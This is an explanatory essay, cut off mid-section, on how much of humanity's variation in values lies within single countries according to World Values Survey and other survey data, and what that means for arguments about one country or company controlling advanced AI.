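# How much of humanity's variation in values lies within single countries, and what that implies for who controls advanced AI

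## The question and the surveys used to answer it

Since 1981 social scientists have asked people in more than a hundred countries a common set of questions about religion, family, morality and politics. On most of these questions, people within one country differ from each other far more than countries' average answers do. Some people infer that one large country already contains most of the variation in human values, so humanity would lose little of that diversity if that country alone controlled the most advanced AI systems. The same reasoning extends to an alliance of democracies, which would contain more people and presumably more variety.

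Drawing that conclusion from the survey finding requires two assumptions. The first is that a country containing most of the variation in values also contains most of whatever diversity is worth keeping. The second is that the people who decide what the AI systems do, perhaps a few hundred employees and officials, share their country's range of values or are at least accountable to people across that range. Either assumption could be false even if the survey finding is true.

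The question matters in practice because companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late 2026 that the leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* put the Chinese lag at about six months and described a common argument for keeping the American lead, which is that if the United States slowed down and China did not, an authoritarian government might build the most powerful technology in history. Others worry about concentrated control of AI no matter who benefits. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reported that Yann LeCun,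 formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, called capture and centralized control of AI the biggest danger because people will get their information through AI. The controller could also be a company rather than a state, and Cotra (2026) argued in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power.

### Variance and the country share

Variance is the usual measure of how much a set of answers differs. It is the average of the squared distances between each answer and the mean. Squaring stops distances above and below the mean from cancelling out. It also gives larger distances extra weight, so an answer four points from the mean adds sixteen times as much to the variance as an answer one point away.

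Imagine a world of two countries, A and B, with four people in each. An interviewer asks all eight whether divorce is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

| Country | Answers | Average | Squared distances from the country's average | Variance inside the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 9, 1, 1, 9 | 5 |
| B | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7 | 9, 1, 1, 9 | 5 |

The average of all eight answers is 6. The squared distances from that average are 16, 4, 0 and 4 for the people of A, and 4, 0, 4 and 16 for the people of B. They add up to 48, and dividing that by eight, the number of people, gives a total variance of 6.

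Within-country variation is how much people's answers differ from their own country's average. Measured as variance, it is 5 in both countries, so its average is 5. Between-country variation is how much the countries' averages differ from each other. If everyone gave their country's average answer, there would be four 5s and four 7s. Each of these is one point from the overall average of 6, so the between-country variance is 1.

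The two parts, 5 and 1, add up to the total of 6. This always happens, provided that each country counts in proportion to its population. In symbols, with p for a country's proportion of all people, v for the variance inside it, m for its average answer and M for the average of everyone:

total variance = sum of p × v + sum of p × (m − M)²

The left-hand sum is the within-country part and the right-hand sum is the between-country part. The country share, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, is the fraction of all variance in an answer that lies between countries. Here it is 1/6, or about 17%, and the other 83% lies within countries.

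Even when the country share is only 17%, countries can differ enough to have different laws. The averages in A and B are two points apart on a ten-point scale. If each country voted on divorce, and everyone above the midpoint of the scale voted for it, the vote would tie in A and pass by three to one in B.

Suppose instead that the answers in A were 1, 2, 2 and 3, and those in B were 8, 9, 9 and 10. The variance inside each country is only 0.5, while the averages, 2 and 9, are each 3.5 points from the overall average of 5.5. The variance between countries is therefore 12.25 out of a total of 12.75, and the country share is 96%. Anyone who knew which country a person came from could guess their answer to within a point.

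The argument for control by one country relies on the real world being more like the original example. Without B, the four people left in that example still have a variance of 5, which is five sixths of the variance of all eight, compared with only about 4% in the contrasting example. But the five-sixths figure depends on A being as internally varied as B. Real countries are not equally varied, so a within-country share calculated over the whole world describes the average country and may be wrong for any particular one. Removing B also removes the only person who answered 10, which the five-sixths figure does not reflect.

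### The World Values Survey and the European Values Study

The figures for real countries come mainly from two research programmes that share much of their questionnaire. The older is the European Values Study (EVS). Jan Kerkhofs of the Catholic University of Leuven and Ruud de Moor of Tilburg University started it, according to the European Values Study's *Survey 1981*. Their group formed in the late 1970s, as the first elections to the European Parliament approached. The study's purpose from the start was to compare countries. According to the European Values Study's *History*, the group wanted to find out whether Europeans shared common values, whether Christian values still permeated European life, and what the answers meant for European unity.

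Interviewers for that first survey aimed to question 1,000 people in each country, plus 200 more aged 18 to 24. The combined data cover 16 countries, including the United States and Canada. Research groups on other continents used the same questionnaire, bringing the total to 26 countries. The World Values Survey (WVS), a series of national surveys of values and beliefs with a common questionnaire, grew out of this work. According to IHSN, a catalogue of survey data, Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, founded it in 1981. The early data were mostly European, and coverage became worldwide only from the second wave.

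The WVS has completed seven waves of interviews: 1981–1984, 1990–1994, 1995–1998, 1999–2004, 2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022. The EVS has completed five, which began in 1981, 1990, 1999, 2008 and 2017. The two organisations worked together on the latest EVS wave, and their questionnaires overlapped by about 70%, according to the European Values Study's *Collaboration with WVS*.

Each national team draws its own sample under rules set out in *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2021 Dataset*, by Gedeshi, Pachulia and colleagues. The target population is everyone aged 18 or over who lives in a private household, and the WVS excludes no one because of nationality, citizenship or language. Teams must reach an effective sample of 1,200 people in countries with more than two million inhabitants and 1,000 in smaller ones. In the WVS, large and diverse countries such as India, China and the United States need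 at least 1,500. An effective sample of a given size is as informative as a purely random sample of that size, so a team that interviews many people in the same few towns needs more interviews to reach it. Some teams, including Argentina's and Chile's, planned for less than the rules require.

Samples of this size estimate a country's average well but can miss rare views. If answers on a ten-point scale typically lie about three points from the average, 1,200 effective interviews estimate a country's average to within about 0.2 points, which is ample for comparing averages. But if one person in a thousand holds a view, about three in ten random samples of 1,200 will include nobody who holds it.

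Most interviews took place face to face, but Australians and Japanese answered by post, and Americans answered by web and telephone. The American exception matters a good deal for this subject.

The two organisations merged their latest completed waves into one file, which is the natural starting point for any estimate of the country share. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, the documentation from a German social-science archive, gives these figures:

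| | EVS | WVS | Joint file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 59,438 | 97,220 | 156,658 |
| Countries and territories | 36 | 66 | 92 |
| Variables | 474 | 613 | 231 |

Ten countries took part in both programmes, so the 36 countries in one and the 66 in the other make 92 in total. The joint file keeps only the questions common to both questionnaires. It averages about 1,500 respondents per national survey, whether the country is Iceland or India. Pooling the answers without weighting them therefore gives one Icelander as much weight as several thousand Indians. The file includes population weights that correct for this, and the formula above must use them if the result is to describe humanity rather than a collection of states.

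The World Values Survey says it covers almost 120 societies and nearly 95% of the world's population. *WVS World Values Survey*, a page from the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, gives figures of over 120 countries and almost 90%. Both sets of figures count every country that has taken part in any wave since 1981, so neither applies to the joint file, which covers 92 countries and territories. The joint file includes only four countries in sub-Saharan Africa (Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe) and omits both South Africa and Saudi Arabia.

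The interview dates also match the file's title only loosely. Interviewers worked in the United States in April and May 2017, in China from July to October 2018, and in India in June and July 2023, where they used only Hindi. Any comparison of Americans with Indians in this file therefore uses answers collected about six years apart.

The World Values Survey (2025) reported that its wave 8 had begun in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand and aimed to include over 80 countries. Work was under way or about to start in the United States, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa and other countries, while teams in Germany, Mexico and elsewhere were still looking for money. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* dates the first fieldwork of its sixth wave to December 2025, with more countries following through 2026. The *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (European Values Study, 2023) scheduled the two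 organisations' joint European survey for 2026 and 2027. A full worldwide successor to the 2017–2022 file will therefore take some time, and national teams may analyse their own results before the public gets them.

### Values, moral attitudes and political attitudes

WVS interviewers ask moral, religious and political questions. For example, they ask whether abortion is justifiable, from 1 for never to 10 for always, and how important God is in the respondent's life, again from 1 to 10. They also ask whether private or government ownership of business and industry should increase, with 1 and 10 as full agreement with one side or the other. The wordings are in *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to selected questions from the survey.

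How much of the variation lies between countries depends on the kind of question asked. It therefore helps to distinguish three kinds, even though the surveys' names make it easy to call them all "values".

Values in the strict sense are broad priorities that determine what a person puts first when good things conflict. In one WVS question, respondents choose the most important and next most important of four national goals: order, more say for the people in government decisions, stable prices and free speech. In another, they choose which qualities children should learn at home from a list that includes independence and obedience. Moral attitudes are judgements of acts, such as abortion, divorce, suicide or accepting a bribe. Political attitudes are views about institutions and policies, such as who should own industry or whether democracy is better than other forms of government. Two people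 can both put free speech first and still disagree about abortion, so variation in one kind of answer is a poor measure of variation in another.

Religious questions cross these boundaries. The importance of God in one's life is close to a broad priority, whereas belief in hell is a belief about what exists. The joint file also contains many questions that belong to none of the three kinds, such as those about respondents' health, their income and whether they have ever signed a petition. Another is whether officials in their country count votes fairly. If Norwegians and Belarusians answer that differently, the reason may be their elections rather than their values. A statement about "most survey questions" therefore may not hold for most values.

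The choice of questions can also raise or lower the result. *World Value Survey Data* selects ten questions because they capture Inglehart's two main dimensions of cultural difference, which run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. Across 65 societies surveyed in the 1990s, the importance of God had a correlation of 0.91 with the traditional end of the first dimension, where 1 is a perfect match, and the view that abortion is never justifiable had a correlation of 0.78. These correlations are between national averages, so they show that countries where people think God is important also tend to be countries where people condemn abortion, but they don't show how much people within each country agree. Still, an analyst who measured the country share on these ten questions alone should expect a higher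 figure than on the whole questionnaire, because Inglehart's dimensions are meant to distinguish countries.

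## Deciding what it means for a group to contain humanity's diversity

The claim that a country contains most of humanity's diversity of values can mean at least four things, and a country can do well on one and badly on another.

Spread is the variance of a group's answers compared with the variance across humanity. In the earlier example of two countries, country A has five sixths of humanity's spread. Presence is whether anyone in the group holds a view that somebody somewhere holds. Weight is the proportion of the group that holds a view, compared with the proportion of humanity that holds it. If a tenth of humanity and a hundredth of a country think suicide is justifiable, the view is present in the country but has a tenth of its worldwide weight. The remaining meaning is whether anyone in the group holds the same combination of views as a given person somewhere in the world.

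The survey finding that most variation lies within countries is about spread. People who worry about losing diversity usually care about presence, weight or combinations instead. Someone who wants every moral outlook to survive and be heard cares about presence. Someone who expects majorities to decide how AI systems behave cares about weight, because a view held by one voter in a thousand will lose nearly every vote. Someone who values whole ways of life cares about combinations, because a way of life consists of many views that fit together.

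### A country whose average differs from the world's

Suppose humanity's answers to some question follow a normal curve, a bell shape with most answers near the average and few at the extremes. Let the total variance be 1 and the country share 25%, so that the variance between countries is 0.25 and the average variance inside them is 0.75. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is in the same units as the answers. It is 1 for humanity, 0.5 for the countries' averages and about 0.87 inside a typical country.

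A country with this typical internal variance and an average 0.5 above the world's would not be unusual. If countries' averages also follow a normal curve, about one person in six lives in a country whose average is at least that high.

The lowest 2.5% of humanity give answers more than 1.96 worldwide standard deviations below the world average. Those answers are more than 2.46 worldwide standard deviations below this country's average, or 2.84 of the country's own standard deviations, and only about 0.23% of its people answer that low. The table gives the same calculation for rarer views and for the opposite end of the scale, in a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States.

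| Who holds the view | Proportion of humanity | Proportion of the country | People in the country | Weight, compared with humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The highest 2.5% of humanity | 2.5% | 4.6% | 15.6 million | 1.8 times as much |
| The lowest 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.23% | 770,000 | 11 times less |
| The lowest one in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.00006% | 190 | 180 times less |
| The lowest one in a million | 0.0001% | less than 0.0000001% | probably none | 1,500 times less |

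This country has 75% of humanity's spread. It also has 770,000 people who hold the view of humanity's lowest 2.5%, enough to support newspapers, congregations and a political party. But that view is less than a tenth as common there as in humanity as a whole, while the view at the opposite end is nearly twice as common. Whether the country "contains most of humanity's diversity" therefore depends on what that phrase means.

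Unlike weight, presence also depends on population. A country of 400,000 people with the same average and variance would have about 900 people who share the view of the lowest 2.5%, and probably nobody who shares the view of the lowest one in 10,000. Large states therefore score well on presence partly because of their size.

The bottom rows of the table are the least reliable because they depend heavily on the shape of the curve's tail, and real answers on a ten-point scale do not follow a normal curve exactly. A single immigrant community or religious sect could hold a view that the curve predicts nobody holds.

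### A country more divided than humanity

A country's spread can also exceed 100% of humanity's. If each yes to a yes/no question counts as 1 and each no as 0, the variance is the proportion who say yes times the proportion who say no. If 25% of humanity say yes, the variance is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. In a country where 50% say yes, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is a third more than humanity's.

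If 75% of the country said yes, its variance would be 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, the same as humanity's. But the country's majority would give the opposite answer from humanity's majority.

A single country can be more divided than humanity as a whole, though not every country can be, because the average variance within countries, weighted by population, cannot exceed the total variance. On religion, Singapore is one such country. Radiance Weekly's *Singapore Leads Global Religious Diversity as Muslims Emerge Fastest Growing Faith* reported on a February 2026 study by the Pew Research Center, an American polling and demography organisation, which scored 201 countries on how evenly their people were spread over seven religious categories. Singapore scored highest, with 9.3 out of 10. The table compares Singapore with the world. Most of its figures come from Radiance Weekly, and the figure for the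 world's religiously unaffiliated people comes from Business Today's *Islam to be world's largest religion by 2035, Christianity surges in Africa*.

| | World, 2020 | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 28.8% | 19% |
| Muslims | 25.6% | 16% |
| Religiously unaffiliated | 24.2% | 20% |
| Hindus | 14.9% | 5% |
| Buddhists, Jews and all other religions | 6.5% | 40% |

Religions have no order from low to high, so their variance is undefined. The usual substitute is the chance that two people picked at random belong to different groups, which for a yes/no question is twice the variance. It is about 77% for the world and 79% for Singapore, so by this measure Singapore is slightly more religiously diverse than humanity as a whole. But Hindus' share of Singapore's population is a third of their share of the world's, and Buddhists' share, 31%, is several times their share of the world's. An evenness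 score like Pew's is highest when all the categories are the same size, and the world's religious groups are not.

### Countries with the same average

Much of the research on cultural differences compares countries' averages, which don't show how much answers vary within a country and show very little about which answers people there give. Two countries can both average 5.5 on a ten-point scale when everyone in one answers 5 or 6, while half the people in the other answer 1 and half answer 10.

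Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, use Brazil and Turkey to illustrate the problem. The social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed a widely used set of national scores, originally based on surveys of IBM staff between 1967 and 1973. On his scale of individualism, meaning how far people feel independent of larger groups, Brazil scores 38 and Turkey 37, and the two countries are also similar on most of his other scales. But beliefs and values vary more among Brazilians than among Turks. Someone choosing between the two countries using only Hofstede's scores would miss this difference.

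Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that even the average and variance together can miss something. For example, answers to the question about four national goals can be described adequately only by the proportion of respondents who choose each goal. Their measure, cultural distance, uses such proportions. It is the between-group share of variation for two populations, averaged over many survey questions. On a single question, it is 0 if both populations give each answer in the same proportions and 1 if each is unanimous in a different answer. On this measure, the distance from the United States is 0.072 for Brazil and 0.120 for Turkey. The gap doesn't cleanly test averages against distributions, because the World Values Survey questions also differ from Hofstede's. Still, a low cultural distance provides evidence about weight that a similar average does not.

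Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, make a more general case for describing cultures by distributions. They start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle so that neighbouring values go together and opposite ones conflict. Someone who puts stimulation (novelty and excitement) first should rank pleasure and self-direction next, and tradition, conformity and security last. Averaging people with opposite priorities produces a profile that fits none of them. If half of a country puts tradition first and the other half puts stimulation first, the average shows no strong preference between the two, even though everyone in the country has one.

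Their alternative is to count people. For each of the ten values in Schwartz's theory, they wrote out how the theory predicts that someone who puts that value first would rank all ten, which gave ten ideal types. They then assigned each respondent to the type whose ranking had the highest correlation with the respondent's own scores, provided the correlation was at least 0.5. The data came from about 92,000 interviews in 30 countries in two rounds of the European Social Survey.

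Nearly every type appeared in every country, but in very different proportions. The type that puts universalism first, meaning concern for all people and for nature, made up 32.0% of Finns and 2.0% of Lithuanians in the later round. The conformity type ranged from 2.4% in Iceland to 22.5% in Bulgaria. So if Finland and Lithuania formed a union and one of them took sole control, nearly every type would still be represented, but some would have much less weight. A type's absence from a sample is also weak evidence that it is absent from the country. The achievement type made up 0.3% of the Estonian sample in one round and 0.0% in the next, which more likely reflects chance in who was sampled than the type's disappearance from Estonia.

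However, the method leaves about 30% of respondents unclassified because they fit none of the ten types. That share ranges from 18.7% in Sweden's later round to 54.0% in Israel's earlier one. Witte and colleagues regard these people's preferences as diffuse and unsystematic. But some of them may have coherent priorities that Schwartz's circle does not predict, and an inventory of humanity's values should take particular care to include them.

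### Combinations of views

A country can match humanity on every question separately and still lack a combination of views. Suppose half of humanity thinks abortion is justifiable, half thinks God is very important in their lives, and the two opinions are unrelated. A quarter of humanity then holds both views. Now suppose a country has the same split on each question, but the people there who think abortion is justifiable are exactly those who don't think God is very important. Nobody in that country holds both views.

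Evidence on the combinations of values people actually hold comes mainly from studies that sort people by all their answers together. In *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013) sorted people in 33 European countries into six classes, which differ in how they rank values and in how strongly they prefer some values to others. *Whose Values Support European Institutions?* describes Europeans as mixtures of a few extreme archetypes and reports that people resembling each archetype live in every member state, though in different proportions. It concludes that European societies "are united in sharing the same diversity".

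That is good evidence that the broad outlooks found in Europe are present throughout Europe. It is weaker evidence about combinations in general, because researchers who sort a continent's people into only six classes will tend to find all six in most places. A country is more likely to lack some combinations when they are defined in finer detail. Thirty yes/no questions, for example, allow over a billion combinations of answers, about three for every American. Neither study covers Asia, Africa or Latin America, where most people live.

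### Views concentrated in one region

A large state is most likely to lack views that hardly exist outside one part of the world. Hinduism is the clearest large example. Outlook India's *India To Have World's Second-Largest Muslim Population By 2070*, a report on Pew projections from November 2026, puts the number of Hindus in India in 2020 at 1.11 billion, or 94.5% of the world's total. According to Pew Research Center's *Hindu population change*, the United States had 3.0 million, more than any other country outside Asia and the Pacific. Hindus therefore made up about 0.9% of Americans, roughly a seventeenth of their 14.9% share of the world's population.

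On the question "are you a Hindu?", most of the variation lies between countries, the reverse of the general finding. India has about 18% of the world's people, and 79% of them are Hindus, compared with about 1% of everyone else. The total variance is 0.149 × 0.851, or about 0.127, and about 0.089 of that lies between India and the rest of the world. Differences between countries therefore account for at least 70% of the variance, and dividing the rest of the world into separate countries could only raise that share. The United States has about 7% of humanity's spread on this question. A few questions like this can be hard to notice in an average that includes a hundred others on which countries differ little.

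Migration changes this only slowly. Outlook India reports a projection of 7.4 million American Hindus by 2070. That would be about 2% of Americans even if the country's population stopped growing, while Hindus are expected to be 14% of humanity. Migrants are also an unusual sample of the places they leave. Pew Research Center attributes the growth of North America's Hindu population mainly to people who moved for economic opportunities, and there is little reason to expect them to hold the full range of views of the 1.11 billion Hindus in India.

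Muslims live in many more countries. Indonesia has the most, followed by Pakistan and India. India's 213 million Muslims are only about a tenth of the 2.02 billion worldwide. Muslims make up 25.6% of humanity but only about 1% of Americans, so their share is smaller in the United States by a factor of twenty or more. Christians are 64.0% of Americans, according to Business Today, which is over twice their share of humanity.

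Religious affiliation is only a rough stand-in for values. Hindus disagree with each other about caste, food and the role of the state, and much of what most Hindus value, such as care for one's parents, is common everywhere. A seventeenfold loss of Hindus therefore causes nearly as large a loss only of convictions that are rare outside Hinduism, such as a duty to protect cows.

Small traditions are harder to trace. Jains, who live mostly in India, hold that people should avoid harming any living thing, including insects, and few other traditions go as far. Pew Research Center's *Global Religious Futures Dataset* groups them under "other religions" with Sikhs, Daoists, Zoroastrians, Wiccans and many folk religions, so a country could match the world's figure for that category without having any Jains. India's 2011 census counted about 4.5 million Jains, or roughly 0.06% of humanity. About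 200,000 American Jains would match that share, but the American census does not ask about religion. Even if there were that many, a national survey of 1,500 people would include about one of them.

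## Splitting the variation question by question

Most of the variation in whether people are Hindu lies between countries, which is unusual for a survey answer. Researchers calculate the share of variation that lies between countries separately for each of a long list of questions. In the studies below, that share ranges from under 10% to almost 40%, with religion and sexuality near the top and people's broad priorities near the bottom.

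### Calculating a country share

The usual procedure treats each answer as a sum of three parts:

answer = overall average + country's departure from that average + person's departure from the country's average

In the earlier example, the overall average was 6 and country A's average was 5, so the person in A who answered 8 has parts of 6, −1 and +3. A statistics program estimates how much each kind of departure varies. With B for the variance of the countries' departures and W for the variance of people's departures within countries:

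country share = B / (B + W)

This is the between-country variance divided by the total variance, as before, but corrected for sampling. Suppose the eight people in the example were random samples from two large countries. The averages of 5 and 7 would then depend partly on which four people the interviewers happened to pick in each country, and correcting for that chance lowers the estimated country share from 17% to about 5%. With 1,200 interviews per country, chance affects the averages so little that the correction hardly matters. Researchers call the uncorrected figure eta-squared and the corrected one the intraclass correlation.

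Other choices, such as how much weight each country gets, change the result much more. A model with a country term gives countries with equal sample sizes equal influence, whatever their populations. The table shows two imaginary worlds in which the variance within every country is 8.

| Countries and their average answers | Country share, countries counted equally | Country share, people counted equally |
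|---|---|---|
| One country of a billion people with an average of 5, and two countries of 10 million with averages of 3 and 7 | 25% | 1% |
| Two countries of a billion people with averages of 3 and 7, and eight countries of 10 million with an average of 5 | 9% | 32% |

Counting countries equally shows how much a typical country differs from others. The population weights described earlier count people equally instead, which can make the result far lower or far higher, as the table shows. Published figures often weight neither countries nor people exactly equally. *Cross-Cultural Differences in a Global "Survey of World Views"* (Saucier, Kenner and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2012 survey of students that sampled 390 in India and 346 in Nepal, although India has more than forty times as many people.

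The choice of countries can matter just as much. An analysis of wave 7 of the World Values Survey, published in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology* online in December 2025 (in print in April 2026), used 59 countries and then 88, the larger set including European data. The results from the two sets correlated at only 0.60. When Saucier and colleagues calculated their figures for 33, 30 and 27 countries, no question's country share changed by more than 0.7 percentage points, but the three to six countries they dropped had samples too small to move the results much.

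This is probably because European countries resemble each other on some questions and not on others. Adding them raises the between-country variance on questions where Europeans as a group answer very differently from everyone else. If their averages are close to the world's, adding them contributes mostly within-country variation, and the country share falls. Anyone who quotes a country share to the nearest percentage point should therefore say which countries it covers.

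The country share also depends on whether the analyst uses single questions or scales, which average several questions on one theme. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to a person's answer to one question, while differences between countries tend to remain. Suppose five questions each have a country share of 12%, countries line up in the same way on all five, and within each country people's answers to any two of the questions have a correlation of 0.3. The average of the five questions then has a country share of about 24%. Both figures are correct, but the lower one describes answers to a single question and the higher one describes a general outlook. Most of the figures below are for single questions.

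### Religion, sexuality and other topics

The wave 7 analysis is the most useful single source because it covers 243 variables from the survey that people usually have in mind when they make the claim about within-country variation. Its average country shares by topic include:

| Topic | Average country share |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Migration | 17% |
| Corruption | 17% |
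| Economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

Most of the variation on each of these topics lies within countries, but the share between countries is more than three times as high for sexuality as for science and technology. An overall average would hide this difference, and would depend on how many questions the questionnaire contains about each topic. Answers about corruption, like those about whether officials count votes fairly, may reflect conditions in a country rather than its people's values.

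Saucier and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of psychological questions separate countries best, so they gathered 281 items from 17 sources, including scales of religiousness, family values, nationalism, morality and personality. In 2012 they recruited 8,883 people, almost all of them college students, in 33 countries that together had about two thirds of the world's population. Teachers handed out flyers with login codes for the online questionnaire, and students who completed it received about 20 dollars. The team could not find partners in Iran, Pakistan or Nigeria. The table gives average country shares in the 30 countries of the main analysis, without the correction for sampling. The right-hand column adjusts for how people tend to use answer scales.

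| Kind of item | Number of items | Average country share | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious practice and experience | 5 | 34% | 26% |
| Ethnic nationalism | 4 | 23% | 18% |
| Common practices, such as children sleeping with their mothers | 6 | 22% | 18% |
| Family values | 8 | 16% | 15% |
| Criteria for judging right and wrong | 22 | 12% | 11% |
| General beliefs about how the world works | 30 | 10% | 10% |
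| Individualism and collectivism | 16 | 10% | 8% |
| Schwartz's ten basic values | 10 | 8% | 7% |
| Personality | 40 | 7% | 7% |
| All 281 items | 281 | 12% | 10% |

Saucier and colleagues made this adjustment because people in some countries may agree more readily with almost any statement. They rescaled all the answers to run from 1 to 6, then expressed each answer relative to the same person's average and spread across the questionnaire. This can also remove real differences, because it understates the agreement of someone who sincerely agrees with many religious and traditional statements. The true figure for religion may therefore lie between 26% and 34%, at least for students.

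At most 42 of the 281 items had a country share of 20% or more. The highest share was 39%, both for how often people pray or meditate in private and for how often they attend religious meetings. The share was 27% for the statement that men and women have different roles to play in society, 24% for the statement that respect for authority is something all children need to learn, and 22% for the statement that the father should be the head of the family. So even on the questions where countries differ most, about three fifths of the variation lies within countries.

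The ranking fits the earlier distinction between values, moral attitudes and political attitudes. Schwartz's basic values, which are values in the strict sense, differ between countries hardly more than personality does, and Saucier and colleagues included personality as a benchmark because they expected it to differ little. Countries differ more in religious observance, family hierarchy and feelings about one's own ethnic group. Two countries whose people rank tradition, pleasure and security similarly may still differ greatly in how many people pray every day.

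A sample of students could distort these figures in either direction. Students in different countries differ less in education than the general populations do, which may hide some of the difference between countries. Students in the same country are also more alike than its general population, which hides some of the difference within it. The World Values Survey avoids this problem by using representative samples. Religion has one of the highest country shares there too, though it is 26% rather than 34%.

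Some of the items ask people to describe their society rather than their own values. The six items on common practices begin with "In this society", and so do most of the 43 items that Saucier and colleagues call normative practices. If everyone in a country described it accurately and used the answer scale in the same way, nearly all the variation in these items would lie between countries. But the average country share of the 43 normative-practice items was only 12%. People from the same country disagreed about their society roughly as much as they disagreed about right and wrong. They may have seen different parts of it, or have meant different things by "strongly agree". So a large within-country share does not by itself prove that a country's people have very different values.

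Another feature of the questionnaire has the opposite effect. Many of the items with high country shares refer to "my religion", "my people" or "my ancestors". If a Greek and a Turk both agree strongly that their people's homeland is sacred, the calculation records no difference between them, though their views may be incompatible because each has a different homeland in mind. Similarly, a devout Hindu and a devout Muslim can give the same answers to all five items on religious practice and experience. The 34% for religion therefore measures how devout people are and leaves out what they believe. The figures on Hindus suggest that a question about the content of belief can have a much higher country share.

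### Basic values and national culture

In *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), the psychologists Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz made the most direct test of whether countries differ in basic values. They examined how much value priorities vary across countries and how far people within a country share them. They repeated the analysis on three datasets that measure values in different ways, so that the result would not depend on a single questionnaire.

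| Questionnaire | Who answered | Countries | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative samples | 19, all in Europe | 42,359 |
| World Values Survey | Representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

Both questions matter because many psychologists define a culture as a system of meanings that its members share. If values belong to culture in this sense, people in one country should largely agree on how important a value is, and country averages should differ. A value that everyone on earth considers important meets only the first condition, and one that divides every country in the same way meets neither.

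Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement on value priorities across countries, and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are false. Values connected with autonomy, relatedness (close ties to other people) and competence were important and widely agreed on everywhere. Only conformity values showed a pattern that made them good candidates for measuring culture as shared meaning. This is consistent with the European counts described earlier, in which the share of people who put conformity first varied widely. Saucier and colleagues, comparing these results with their own, add that Fischer and Schwartz also found larger country differences for values related to religion.

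Fischer and Schwartz examined and rejected two possible reasons why questionnaires might hide real differences between countries. The first is that many people judge themselves against their neighbours. Someone who is obedient by world standards may report that conformity matters little to them if the people around them are even more obedient. The second is that people use answer scales differently.

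Their finding of consensus changes how to read a low country share. The share is a ratio, so it can be low because people disagree a great deal within every country or because nobody disagrees much anywhere. On a six-point scale, the country share is 10% if the variance is 0.05 between countries and 0.45 within them, and also if it is 0.25 between countries and 2.25 within them. Answers typically lie about 0.7 points from the world average in the first case and about 1.6 points in the second.

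These two situations support different conclusions about control by one country. If nearly everyone values competence and close relationships, then people in almost any country would want an AI system to respect them, and the rest of humanity would lose little on these values. If people in every country are deeply divided about something, the country in control contains the disagreement, but the AI system's behavior will depend on which side is in charge. People who say that "most variation is within countries" often have the reassuring first situation in mind, but the statistic is equally compatible with the second.

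Schwartz has argued that low consensus among individuals does not refute the existence of national cultures. In his account, a culture exists outside any individual, in the values that a society's institutions emphasise, and is not an average of what people think. These institutions put pressure on everyone who lives there. Schools, courts and employers reward some kinds of behaviour and discourage others, but people who grow up under the same pressures can respond to them very differently.

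The distinction is useful even for someone who doesn't accept Schwartz's whole theory. A country may contain every opinion about whether parents should hit their children, but it has one law. Two countries with almost the same mix of opinions can have opposite laws, and children grow up differently as a result. So surveys of what people think could greatly understate how much societies differ in the way they work. But Schwartz's position makes national culture harder to test. If widespread disagreement within a country doesn't count as evidence against a shared culture, researchers need something else that would, such as institutions that don't fit the emphasis the theory assigns to them.

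### Work values and economic preferences

Studies in management and economics have produced similar results. Multinational companies long used national scores such as Hofstede's to adapt their personnel policies to each country. *Differences in Work Values* (2014) analyzes individuals' answers on the values Hofstede studied and finds that about 85% of the variation lies within countries. Some of that 85% is error, because random mistakes in people's answers count as within-country variation. Even so, a manager who knows only an applicant's nationality knows little about that applicant's attitude to work.

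*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018) describes the Global Preference Survey, which measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism and some related traits in about 80,000 people across 76 countries. Its main advantage over most values questionnaires is how researchers chose its questions. They had people make choices with real money, then kept the survey questions that best predicted those choices.

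To measure patience, interviewers asked people to choose between a payment today and a larger payment in 12 months. The next question offered more for waiting if they took the money today, and less if they chose to wait. Five such choices narrow down how much extra money would get someone to wait a year. The result counts for 71% of the patience score, and people's own rating of their willingness to wait counts for the rest. The risk questions similarly asked people to choose between an even chance of winning a sum of money and guaranteed payments of various sizes. For altruism, people said how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate and how willing they were to give to good causes.

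On these preferences too, people within countries differ more than countries do. The survey's analysts rescaled each preference so that the variance across all individuals is 1, so the variance between countries equals the country share. If that share is less than half, countries' averages typically lie less than 0.71 worldwide standard deviations from the world average.

The payments in the patience and risk questions were in local currency and scaled to each country's median household income. Without scaling, the same sums would have been worth months of income in poor countries and a day's income in rich ones, and that difference in stakes could have shown up as a difference in patience. Scaling the payments is sensible, but it is another decision about wording that can change the country share.

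The same source also shows why a figure for "altruism" or "patience" may not apply to other questions with the same name. It matches its own measures with the World Values Survey questions that seemed closest to them, and compares how the two surveys rank countries. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

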